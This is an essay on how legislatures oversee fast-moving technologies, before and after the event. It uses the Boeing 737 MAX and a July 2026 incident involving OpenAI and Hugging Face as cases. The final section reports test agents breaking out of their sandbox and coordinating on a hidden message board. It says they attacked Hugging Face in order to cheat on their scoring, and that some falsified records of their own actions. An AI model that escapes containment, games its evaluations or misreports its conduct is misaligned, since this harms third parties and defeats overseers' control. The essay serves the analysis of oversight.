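# Legislative oversight of fast-deploying technologies, before and after the event

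## What it means for a legislature to oversee before or after the event

Legislative oversight is the control that a parliament or congress exercises over the government and, through it, over the industries the government regulates. *Overview of parliamentary oversight tools and mechanisms* (Duri, Angélico and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the three main functions of a parliament, alongside making laws and representing citizens. In ex ante oversight, a legislature exercises control before the executive or a company acts, through statutes, mandates, budgets, appointments or required approvals. In ex post oversight, it scrutinizes a decision or event that has already happened, through questions, hearings, inquiries, audits and reviews of how a law has worked.

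Political scientists built most of the theory on subjects that change slowly, such as clean air rules, doctors' fees and national budgets. A committee that held a hearing on a pollution rule a year after an agency issued it would usually find the rule and the factories unchanged. By contrast, a company can release a new artificial intelligence (AI) model to millions of people between two committee sittings, and may have replaced it by the time a witness testifies about a failure. For such technologies, the choice between acting early and acting late may determine whether control has any effect.

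### The tools on each side

Budgets show the difference most clearly, because the legislature handles the same money twice. Stapenhurst and Imbeau, in *Contemporary Developments in Parliamentary Oversight in Francophone Countries*, set out a typical schedule for the fiscal year 2017. The finance ministry prepares the budget from January to September 2016, and parliament examines and adopts it between October and December. Departments spend the money during 2017. The state audit office then checks the accounts, and parliament passes a budget settlement act in October 2018. Parliament's approval of the budget is ex ante oversight, and its evaluation of the spending, which ends with a vote almost two years later, is ex post oversight. Stapenhurst and Imbeau cite research that rates the British Parliament low on ex ante budget control and high on ex post control, which the researchers attribute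 to its powerful Public Accounts Committee. The French parliament rates medium on ex ante control and high on ex post control.

Outside the budget, a legislature's main ex ante tool is the statute, which can specify what an agency must do, what it may not do and whose consent it needs. Legislatures also have softer tools. *Parliamentary Oversight of the Executive in the OSCE Region* (2025), a study by ODIHR, the democracy office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, reproduces a classification by Elena Griglio, a political scientist and Italian Senate official. Griglio's ex ante group includes debates on the government's plans, resolutions that steer a policy, votes of confidence, and the mandates that some parliaments give ministers on European Union business.

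Only two tools in Griglio's scheme are purely ex post: committees of inquiry and select committees (in the UK, cross-party committees of members of Parliament that examine a department or subject and publish reports). Parliamentary questions belong to a hybrid group, since members can ask about future plans as well as past failures. Duri and colleagues report that ministers have three weeks to answer in Ghana and six days in Denmark and Norway, and that answers to written questions often arrive late whatever the deadline. A summons has more force than a question because it obliges an official to appear or to produce papers. In the US, congressional committees can do this by issuing a subpoena, which is a legally binding order.

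Legislatures can also review their own laws after passing them. Griglio (2019), in *Post-Legislative Scrutiny as a Form of Executive Oversight*, compared how four national parliaments and the European Parliament check whether a law took effect and what it achieved. Griglio classes some, such as the German Bundestag, as passive because they read evaluations written by the government or outside agencies. Others have informally set up their own research units, and a few have formal procedures. Griglio thinks only formal procedures can produce "hard" oversight, meaning a result that binds the government.

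Some tools are difficult to classify as ex ante or ex post. *Measuring Ex Post Parliamentary Oversight*, by Stapenhurst, Eboutou and Jacobs, lists the confirmation of appointments as an ex post tool, alongside impeachment and votes of no confidence. That makes sense if the appointment is itself the executive decision under review. But a confirmation hearing takes place before the appointee starts the job, so it is an ex ante tool for controlling what the appointee does.

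### Whether acting beforehand counts as oversight

Scholars have never agreed on what "oversight" covers. Stapenhurst and Imbeau contrast two definitions. Allen Schick (1976) confined oversight to supervising policies and programmes already in force, while Roberta Maffio (2002) also included supervising the government's legislative proposals before they become law. Schick's usage is in line with the older American literature, where definitions vary but share a focus on "review after the fact", according to Maricut-Akbik (2020) in *Q&A in legislative oversight*.

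Other definitions are even broader. Morris Ogul, writing in the same year as Schick, counted as oversight any behaviour by legislators or their staff that affects the bureaucracy, whether or not they intended the effect. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin (2023) treats oversight as a series of actions that serve as symbols and signals between the branches of government. Using this definition, Selin finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had thought.

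The definition of oversight determines what a researcher counts. Suppose a legislature writes a detailed statute, requires an agency to get approval for each major step and then holds hardly any hearings. It has neglected oversight by Schick's measure but done a great deal of it by a wide one. Griglio points out that counting a parliament's part in making law as oversight blurs the boundary between the two functions. But comparing a rule made in advance with an inquiry held afterwards requires a word that covers both, and the wide definition provides one.

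### Delegation and its four controls

Legislatures need to oversee executive bodies because they delegate work to them. Members of a parliament cannot certify aircraft or test AI models themselves, so they hand the task to a ministry or agency that has the staff and expertise. Economists call this a principal–agent relationship. The agent (here the executive body) acts for the principal (the legislature), but knows more about the work and may have aims of its own. Maricut-Akbik describes two ways the agent can exploit what it knows. It can hide facts about itself before it gets the job (adverse selection) or hide its conduct afterwards (moral hazard). Agency loss is the difference between what the principal wanted and what it gets.

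Scholars disagree about how bad the loss is. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One expects bureaucrats to use their expertise to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating amounts to abdicating. The other points to the amount of oversight legislatures actually do and thinks it is enough to contain the problem.

In 1991, Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins drew up a list of four controls for the American Congress. Kaare Strøm's article *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) applied the list to parliaments. Maricut-Akbik sorts the controls by timing: contract design and screening are ex ante, while monitoring and reporting requirements, along with institutional checks, are ex post.

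An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, is one example of an agent. Contract design means writing the institute's mandate, which sets the models it should test, its powers and its budget. Screening means choosing its director, perhaps after a hearing. Monitoring and reporting cover its annual report, its answers to members' questions and the evidence its staff give to a committee. An institutional check is another body with the power to object, such as a court that can strike down the institute's decisions.

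The two categories overlap somewhat. A legislature receives reports after the event, but it has to impose the duty to report beforehand, and a committee that forgot to do so may find at its hearing that nobody kept the records it wants. Institutional checks can also work early, as when a second agency must sign before a decision takes effect. The scheme classifies each control by when it affects the agent's conduct, which may be long after the legislature set it up.

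### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two styles of monitoring, police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, the legislature inspects a sample of what an agency does, looking for violations and hoping to discourage others. With fire alarms, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or the legislature, and then waits for them to do so.

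Legislators have good reasons to prefer waiting for alarms. Patrols use up time on agencies that are behaving well. Alarms direct attention to matters that constituents already care about, and a member who answers one gets the credit. A lack of hearings is therefore weak evidence that a legislature is neglecting oversight, since it may simply have heard no alarm.

The main objection is that the groups that raise the alarm are, by definition, affected by the agency's decision, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Bawn (1994) makes this point in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, commenting on a formal model by Lupia and McCubbins. In that model, a legislature can believe a report if the group has gone to some expense to make it, would be penalized for lying, or is known to share the legislature's interests. Bawn adds that the groups with most at stake in regulation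 are its winners and losers, whose preferences are usually more extreme than those of either Congress or the agency. Congress knows roughly what an environmental group and a coal industry association each want from an air quality standard, but it is less likely to know exactly what effect the present standard is having. Legislators can therefore discount for bias, but they may have no neutral account to use instead.

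Fire-alarm oversight also depends on someone noticing the problem, which is harder with new technologies. A factory's neighbours can smell the smoke, but the users of an AI model cannot see how it behaved in the developer's laboratory, and most of the few people who can are the developer's employees. This kind of oversight is also designed to start only after a decision has hurt someone or at least become visible, which is tolerable if the harm is small or reversible.

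Maricut-Akbik notes that scholars also dispute whether police-patrol oversight is really centralised, as McCubbins and Schwartz claimed. No parliament as a whole reviews government measures systematically. Separate committees do the work, often in response to a scandal, and in those cases police-patrol oversight looks much like fire-alarm oversight.

Committees do, however, spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, according to several studies cited by MacDonald and McGrath (2016), who reject the older view that Congress is unwilling to do this work. Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

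### Control through procedure

Other scholars argue that all monitoring comes too late, and that legislatures know this. In 1987, McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed that legislators control agencies mainly through the procedures they impose on them. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), they explained why correction after the event often fails, even when the legislature sees everything the agency does.

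They draw the argument in two dimensions, but it also works in one. Suppose the strictness of a pollution rule runs from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives would like 2, the Senate 4 and the President 8, and each judges a rule only by its distance from that ideal. The existing rule is 0. Assuming Congress cannot override a veto, all three must agree to change the rule. They settle on 3, which each prefers to 0.

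Now the agency enforces the law as though it were set at 7. The House and the Senate both want to go back to the old bargain at 3. The President is 1 away from 7 and would be 5 away from 3, so the President vetoes the correction. Nothing else can pass either, because any move from 7 makes at least one of the three worse off. The same holds for every point between 2 and 8, so an agency that stays inside that range is safe from reversal.

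If the agency goes as far as 10, all three agree that it has gone too far, but they cannot restore the bargain. The President will accept nothing below 6, since anything lower is further from 8 than 10 is. The new law therefore falls between 6 and 8. By creating a new status quo, the agency has broken up the coalition that wrote the statute. McCubbins and colleagues concede that this result assumes the game is played only once, and that repeated dealings between the same parties can produce more complicated patterns.

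Their remedy is to constrain the agency before it decides. When legislators know what outcome they want, they can write it into the law. When the subject is too uncertain or changes too quickly for that, they can instead shape the agency's decision-making process, which works in two ways.

One way a legislature can influence a regulator is by deciding who must supply information and proof. A manufacturer has to prove a drug safe before selling it, whereas under the chemicals law of the time the regulator had to prove a substance dangerous to keep it off the market. That difference alone shifts influence from one set of interests to another. McCubbins and colleagues use the term "stacking the deck" for procedures that favour the groups the enacting coalition meant to favour, without anyone in Congress having to watch the regulator.

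The other channel is delay. Under formal rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with cross-examination and produce a written record of evidence before the new rule takes effect. This process is slow and costly, partly by design. The delay stops the agency from presenting politicians with a fait accompli and gives the old coalition time to act while its bargain is still the status quo.

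Evidence on deck-stacking is mixed at best. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Balla, 1998) tested the idea on a reform of the fees paid to doctors by Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. If procedures stack the deck, the agency should have been most responsive to the doctors whom the reform was meant to benefit, but it was more responsive to those who expected their fees to fall. Balla concludes that some procedures do not work as instruments of political control, but not that Congress had little influence over the agency.

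Hall and Miler (2008) object more mildly that procedure reduces but does not remove the need for legislators to intervene afterwards. Some procedures depend on such intervention, such as a right to complain, which achieves little if no legislator takes up the complaint.

### Public bodies, companies and the meaning of "before"

The theory so far is about legislatures overseeing public bodies. Economists also use the terms *ex ante* and *ex post* when they study how the state should make companies careful. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety rules, which apply whether or not anyone is hurt, with liability, which lets victims sue after they are harmed. Shavell argues that liability works better where companies understand their own risks better than a regulator does, and that it costs less to run because courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation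 works better where a company could not pay for all the damage it might cause, or where it would probably escape a lawsuit, for instance because the harm is hard to trace. Shavell concludes that societies do well to use both.

Legislators often have to answer both questions at once, and debates go wrong when people confuse them. A parliament may regulate companies strictly in advance but barely scrutinize the regulator, or it may question the regulator every month while leaving companies free to do as they like. Any example therefore needs to specify who is under oversight and whether the control comes before or after that party's decision.

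For example, an AI safety institute might test a new model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) shortly before its release. Months later, a legislative committee might question the institute about the test. The table places these events and the steps around them across all four positions.

| Who is overseen | Before the decision | After the decision |
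|---|---|---|
| The institute, deciding how to test and what to report | The legislature sets the institute's mandate and budget | A committee questions the director, months later, about how good the test was |
| The developer, deciding whether to release the model | The institute tests the model before its release | The developer files an incident report on a serious safety failure, or its executives testify to a committee |

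The test is ex ante oversight of the developer, while the committee's questioning is ex post oversight of the institute. If the committee finds that the institute rushed its work, it is too late for that model, which the public is already using, but the finding may improve the test of the next one. The executive conducts the test, and the legislature influences it through the institute's mandate. The legislature has little influence where a minister created the institute without an act of parliament and can change its task without one.

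The lower row also fits principal–agent theory poorly, because no legislature appointed the developer to do anything. A legislature can still oversee a body that is not its agent. Maricut-Akbik studied the European Parliament's questions to the European Central Bank about banking supervision from 2013 to 2018, a case chosen partly because the bank is not the Parliament's agent. Without a principal–agent relationship, what a legislature can demand depends on the powers a statute has given it.

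Whether oversight comes before or after the event also depends on which event is meant. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people in the United States. Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The act was an ex post response to those deaths and a strong ex ante control on every drug that came afterwards.

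McCubbins and colleagues trace a similar sequence in air pollution. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency make rules with few formalities. The courts then interpreted the law as including a duty to stop clean areas from getting dirtier. According to the article, the coalition behind the law had not foreseen this and could not undo it. In 1977 Congress rewrote the agency's procedures to require a fuller written record and clearer reasons for its decisions. Congress had largely lost the argument about the earlier policy, but the new procedures could help protect it from future surprises.

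Much ex ante control starts as the last stage of an ex post inquiry, so the two compete less than their names suggest, at least where the first event was survivable and a second of the same kind is likely. The time between the first event and the new law still matters, because the old rules apply in the meantime.

### Speed and knowledge

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law and the institutions that govern it. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the phrase in the title of a 2011 collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. Part of the gap arises because drafters describe the technology they know, and their descriptions become outdated. The rest arises because institutions follow their own schedules. The budget cycle in Stapenhurst and Imbeau's example takes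 34 months from the first preparations to the settlement act, and formal rulemaking adds a notice, a round of comments, a hearing and a written record. McCubbins and colleagues see slow procedure as partly a virtue, because it holds the agency back until politicians can react. But it does not delay a company that can release a product without permission. In that case only the overseer is delayed, and whether scrutiny after the event can keep up depends on how many weeks or years each stage takes.

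Legislating faster would remove only part of the difficulty, because legislatures also lack knowledge about new technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a society can easily change a technology while it is young, but does not yet know enough about the harm it will do to decide what to change. Once the harm is obvious, companies have invested, users depend on the technology and other systems have grown up around it, so change is slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. A legislature that acted at once on that finding would have had great influence over the technology, but would have used it to reduce dust. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would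 solve the problem. He advised choosing technologies and policies that remain easy to correct after a mistake. Expiry dates in statutes serve the same aim.

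## The Boeing 737 MAX: a full cycle from accident to new law

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Congress investigated Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and rewrote the law on certifying aircraft in December 2020. Enough time has passed to see how well the new law has worked.

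### Delegation before the crashes

An airliner cannot enter service in the United States until the FAA certifies its design. Congress lets the agency delegate parts of that work. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a study for the Congressional Research Service, reports that American aviation regulators have relied on private individuals to inspect and test aircraft since the 1920s. In 2005 the FAA set up its current delegation programme, Organization Designation Authorization. A manufacturer in the programme forms a unit of its own employees, who act on the FAA's behalf to check that a design complies with the rules. The FAA argues that this lets its own engineers concentrate on new or safety-critical features.

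The FAA delegated more of the MAX's certification work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to the company. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In principal–agent terms, Congress had delegated to the FAA, which had delegated to Boeing employees. When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39 percent of those who answered said they had experienced "undue pressure".

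Congress wanted the FAA to delegate more. The FAA Reauthorization Act, which became law on 5 October 2018, directed the agency to set targets for faster certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019), a trade commentary on a New York Times investigation, went further and said the FAA could no longer choose whether to delegate. Elias describes the act in milder terms. The act also added some supervision, including a central office, described in the U.S. Code, to keep the FAA's audits of delegated work consistent. A report on the new law in AIN (2018), an aviation trade publication, highlighted a dropped proposal to move air traffic control to an independent organization, rather than delegation.

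The 2018 act cannot have caused the MAX's flaws, because the FAA had certified the aircraft 19 months earlier. But when legislators extended delegation, they did not know that the FAA had recently certified a flawed aircraft under it.

### Two crashes in 132 days

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected this, the software reset after five seconds and pushed again.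 Before the first crash, few pilots knew MCAS existed, because Boeing, with the FAA's approval, had left it out of their manual.

| Date | Event | Days since previous event | Days since first crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | FAA certifies the 737 MAX | – | –600 |
| 5 October 2018 | FAA Reauthorization Act becomes law | 576 | –24 |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia (189 deaths) | 24 | 0 |
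| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes (157 deaths) | 132 | 132 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the MAX | 3 | 135 |
| 1 April 2019 | House committee sends its first requests for records | 19 | 154 |
| 16 September 2020 | Committee publishes its final report | 534 | 688 |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA lifts the grounding | 63 | 751 |
| 27 December 2020 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act becomes law | 39 | 790 |

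Within weeks of the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a change to the software, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Elias gives the risk as 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times what the FAA considered acceptable. The agency had already ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for countering the nose-down movements. It judged that this would contain the risk until July 2019, while Boeing rewrote the software, and let the aircraft keep flying.

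Congress asked about the Lion Air crash. On 14 February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the chairs of the House committee and its aviation subcommittee. The FAA described the crash as a "one-off", according to the House committee, and put most of the blame on the pilots. Bahrami later told committee staff that he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. The second crash came 24 days after the briefing. In the terms of the oversight literature, the first crash was a public "fire alarm", and the legislators checked it with the agency that had certified the aircraft.

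China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and by then airlines worldwide had 387 in service. The committee's figures imply that Boeing had delivered fewer than 250 by the time of the first crash, so the number at risk had grown by more than half while the FAA waited for the new software.

### What the committee learned

During its 18-month investigation, the committee held five hearings, conducted two dozen official interviews and collected about 600,000 pages of records. Whistleblowers also came forward. The committee obtained facts about the MAX that the FAA had never had.

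The most damaging information came from a simulator test in November 2012. FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds to a fault such as an unwanted MCAS activation. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. Boeing replied that no rule required it to report the result.

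Other records showed how Boeing had kept attention away from MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid the training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

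The FAA first saw a complete account of MCAS in January 2019, when it reviewed its own certification work after the Lion Air crash. It had relied on Boeing to learn about the system, much as AI safety institutes rely on developers. The draft review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The committee considered this the strongest evidence that the regulations were inadequate, because a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in five months.

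Three inquiries all wanted some reform of delegation and disagreed mostly about how far it should go. In the House report, Democratic staff accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that it served the industry it was supposed to control. A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate and effective, though it wanted Boeing's certification staff to be more independent. It also thought that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. The department's inspector general took a middle position in February 2021, finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the process was deficient.

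The committee had more trouble getting records from the FAA than from Boeing. Boeing supplied nearly 550,000 pages and the FAA about 42,000. Seventeen months after the first request, the Department of Transportation, which handled the FAA's records, still would not say which searches it had completed. It let staff read the draft review of MCAS remotely but refused to hand it over. The Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, Roger Wicker, complained of similar treatment, so hostility between a Democratic committee and a Republican administration was not the only cause. Congress sets the FAA's mandate and funds its work, but still could not get the agency's records quickly.

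### What the 2020 act changed

DeFazio brought a reform bill to the House floor on 17 November 2020 (Congressional Record, 2020). Congress then included a negotiated version, the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, in a year-end spending package.

The act kept delegation but put it under closer control. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and must assign its own safety advisers to the largest manufacturers' units. The act prohibits supervisors from harassing these employees or giving them other work that interferes with their certification duties. The FAA may not delegate a safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Congress also repealed two provisions of the 2018 act, passed little more than two years earlier, that had pressed the agency to streamline its work.

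The new law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA how systems like MCAS work and how they can fail, and to report anything important they discover later. Withholding this information carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Pilots' manuals must also describe automated flight controls. The duty to disclose would probably cover the 2012 simulator test, which Boeing had been free to keep to itself. Congress changed who has to supply the information rather than specifying how to design a flight control system, which is the kind of procedural control that McCubbins and colleagues recommended.

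Congress also required the FAA to brief congressional committees every 90 days until the end of fiscal year 2023, and to appoint a 24-member panel to examine delegation and safety culture at the manufacturers. The FAA also had to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. It already required these of airlines but not of manufacturers, according to *Division V*, a summary from Senator Cantwell's office.

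### The law after 2020

One of the act's requirements was relaxed as soon as it took effect. From 27 December 2022 the act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and what to deal with first. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner family without one. The FAA had exempted the MAX after Boeing argued that installing the system would be impractical and expensive. The committee thought the system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes. When the deadline arrived, two versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, were still awaiting certification. Boeing argued that pilots were safer with the same cockpit across the family.

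Congress lifted the deadline for these versions in a spending act signed two days after the deadline had passed. In exchange, it set conditions, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, for the whole MAX family. The aircraft must have an additional, calculated measure of the angle of attack, and pilots must be able to switch off stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must refit existing aircraft within three years of the 737-10's certification. At the start of 2026 the FAA had certified neither version, so the three years had not begun.

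The FAA was also slow to carry out the act. It should have appointed the expert panel by the end of January 2021 but took until early 2023. It should have finished the rule on safety management systems around January 2023 but issued it in April 2024.

Both measures were unfinished on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 soon after takeoff, killing nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug during a repair and closed it without refitting its four bolts. In June 2025 it blamed inadequate training and supervision at Boeing, and also faulted the FAA's inspections. Most of the 2020 act concerns the approval of designs, so a manufacturing error is weak evidence against it. The error reflects worse on the delay, because the late measures dealt with how manufacturers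 manage safety in general, though nobody can show that finishing them on time would have prevented it.

The FAA acted much faster this time, grounding 171 aircraft the next day. It also limited Boeing's 737 production to 38 a month. Congress amended the certification statute again in May 2024. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual MAX aircraft, a task the agency had taken back in 2019, and in October it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

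### Whether an earlier inquiry would have helped

The committee opened its investigation only after the second crash. At the same speed, an inquiry that began the day after the first, the Lion Air crash, would still have uncovered the simulator test only after the second. The crashes were 132 days apart, and it took 212 days to get from the first request for records to the hearing of 30 October 2019 that made the test public.

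Congress could still have helped by pressing the FAA to ground the aircraft, and it did not need 600,000 pages of records to do so. The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes, which the agency had before the February briefing, might have been enough.

The slowness of the inquiry mattered much less once the FAA had grounded the MAX. The grounding lasted 616 days, and the committee published its final report before the FAA lifted it. In that time, engineers also found a wiring problem unrelated to either crash, and Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training. The bill became law 39 days after the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly, so passengers on the first flights relied on the regulator's fixes to the MAX, before Congress had changed the certification system.

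The FAA could ground the MAX because airliners are large, registered and few in number, and because it already had the power to stop them with a single order. Grounding was expensive for Boeing and the airlines, which helps to explain why the FAA hesitated after the first crash. Congress did not order the grounding, but its inquiry depended on it, because the public would otherwise have kept flying on the MAX while the committee read Boeing's emails.

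## Congress and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task on its own over many steps. According to Fox News, Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models. Members of Congress first wrote to OpenAI ten days after the company disclosed its part in the attack, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing ten weeks after the disclosure. By early December, most of what Congress knew about the incident still came from OpenAI or from people OpenAI had given access.

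### The incident and the outside review

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had entered its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards lowered. OpenAI later said the models had also entered accounts on four other services (MeriTalk, 2026).

This was a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and it went off because the attack had a victim who noticed. No alarm had reached Congress in May or June, although agents got past OpenAI's barrier to the internet on 26 May and OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. The systems flagged suspicious activity again on 5 July, and the tests continued each time. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, took these dates from reports that came out in August.

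The fullest outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the test's answers. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents also falsified records of their own actions, always on a small scale.

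OpenAI set the scope of METR's review, including the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from the last seven days of that period. The review excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, but METR reports that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the places it marks. METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

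METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. It was more worried about the pressure of knowing that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR admits that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh criticism against future access.

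### The letters

On 30 July, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complained that the incident had not yet led to significant congressional oversight. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) called for immediate hearings and for Congress to obtain the incident reports. The first letter went out the next day, and others followed over the following six weeks.

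| Date | Sender | Position in Congress | Request to OpenAI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Representatives Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez | Republican subcommittee chair and its senior Democrat | A briefing | None |
| 10 August | Casar and 28 other House Democrats | Minority | The logs, and answers to 23 questions | 24 August |
| 2 September | Casar | Minority | Full answers to the same questions | 15 September |
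| 9 September | Senator Richard Blumenthal | Minority | Answers to seven questions | 24 September |
| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley | Republican subcommittee chair | Answers to 16 questions, and documents | 1 October |

The earliest letter came from Representatives Ogles and Ramirez, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They asked how OpenAI had failed to detect and stop the activity as it happened. Although Ogles belonged to the majority, this letter was also the mildest, because they requested only a briefing, which usually takes place in private.

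The House Democrats wanted much more. Casar (2026) and the other signatories asked OpenAI to publish the incident logs and to provide a timeline, the name of each model and the risk level OpenAI had assigned to it under its own safety policy. They also asked how often in the past year a model inside the company had exceeded its permissions, and how many of those cases OpenAI had reported to anyone. Most of their questions about the attack itself referred to "the agent", in the singular. Sixteen days later METR put the number of attackers at about 700, so even well-briefed legislators had been asking about a much smaller event than the one that occurred.

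OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and mostly referred the members to material that was already public, including its own report, a conference presentation and METR's review. The magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had supplied some of the logs, but in a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) told the company that it had failed to release the logs and that its answer, though "insufficient", revealed serious security errors.

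Casar listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open. A footnote in its reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026", but OpenAI did not describe or count them. It also did not give the models' risk levels, name any government agency it had informed, or explain what had happened to the data and credentials the agents took. Anthropic, a rival developer that had disclosed three similar incidents on 30 July, received a parallel letter from House Democrats. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar judged its reply no better in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

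OpenAI had a plausible reason to withhold the logs, since Casar wanted them made public and they probably contain working methods of attack, though a committee could have received them in confidence. That reason does not apply to the rest of the list. A hacker could do little with the number of times a model exceeded its permissions or the date OpenAI classified it.

Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, focused on the outside review. He asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, and why they had received data for only a limited period. His letter states that OpenAI gave them only one week of data, which is slightly unfair, because the agreed period covered 18 days. His other evidence was stronger. Independent researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and they suggested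 that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Neither OpenAI nor its invited reviewers had published this, and Congress learned it from the independent researchers.

### Hawley's investigation and the hearing

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, broke the news of his investigation on 10 September. Besides the 16 answers, he wanted source code, logs, internal communications and OpenAI's agreements with its outside reviewers. He called the company "reckless", saying it had continued the tests after it knew that agents were misbehaving. METR's review could not settle that charge because it did not establish when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour. Hawley acknowledged that the review was limited and gave this as a reason for Congress to find out more. He also complained that the reviewers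 could not query the unreleased model behind 95 percent of the attack activity.

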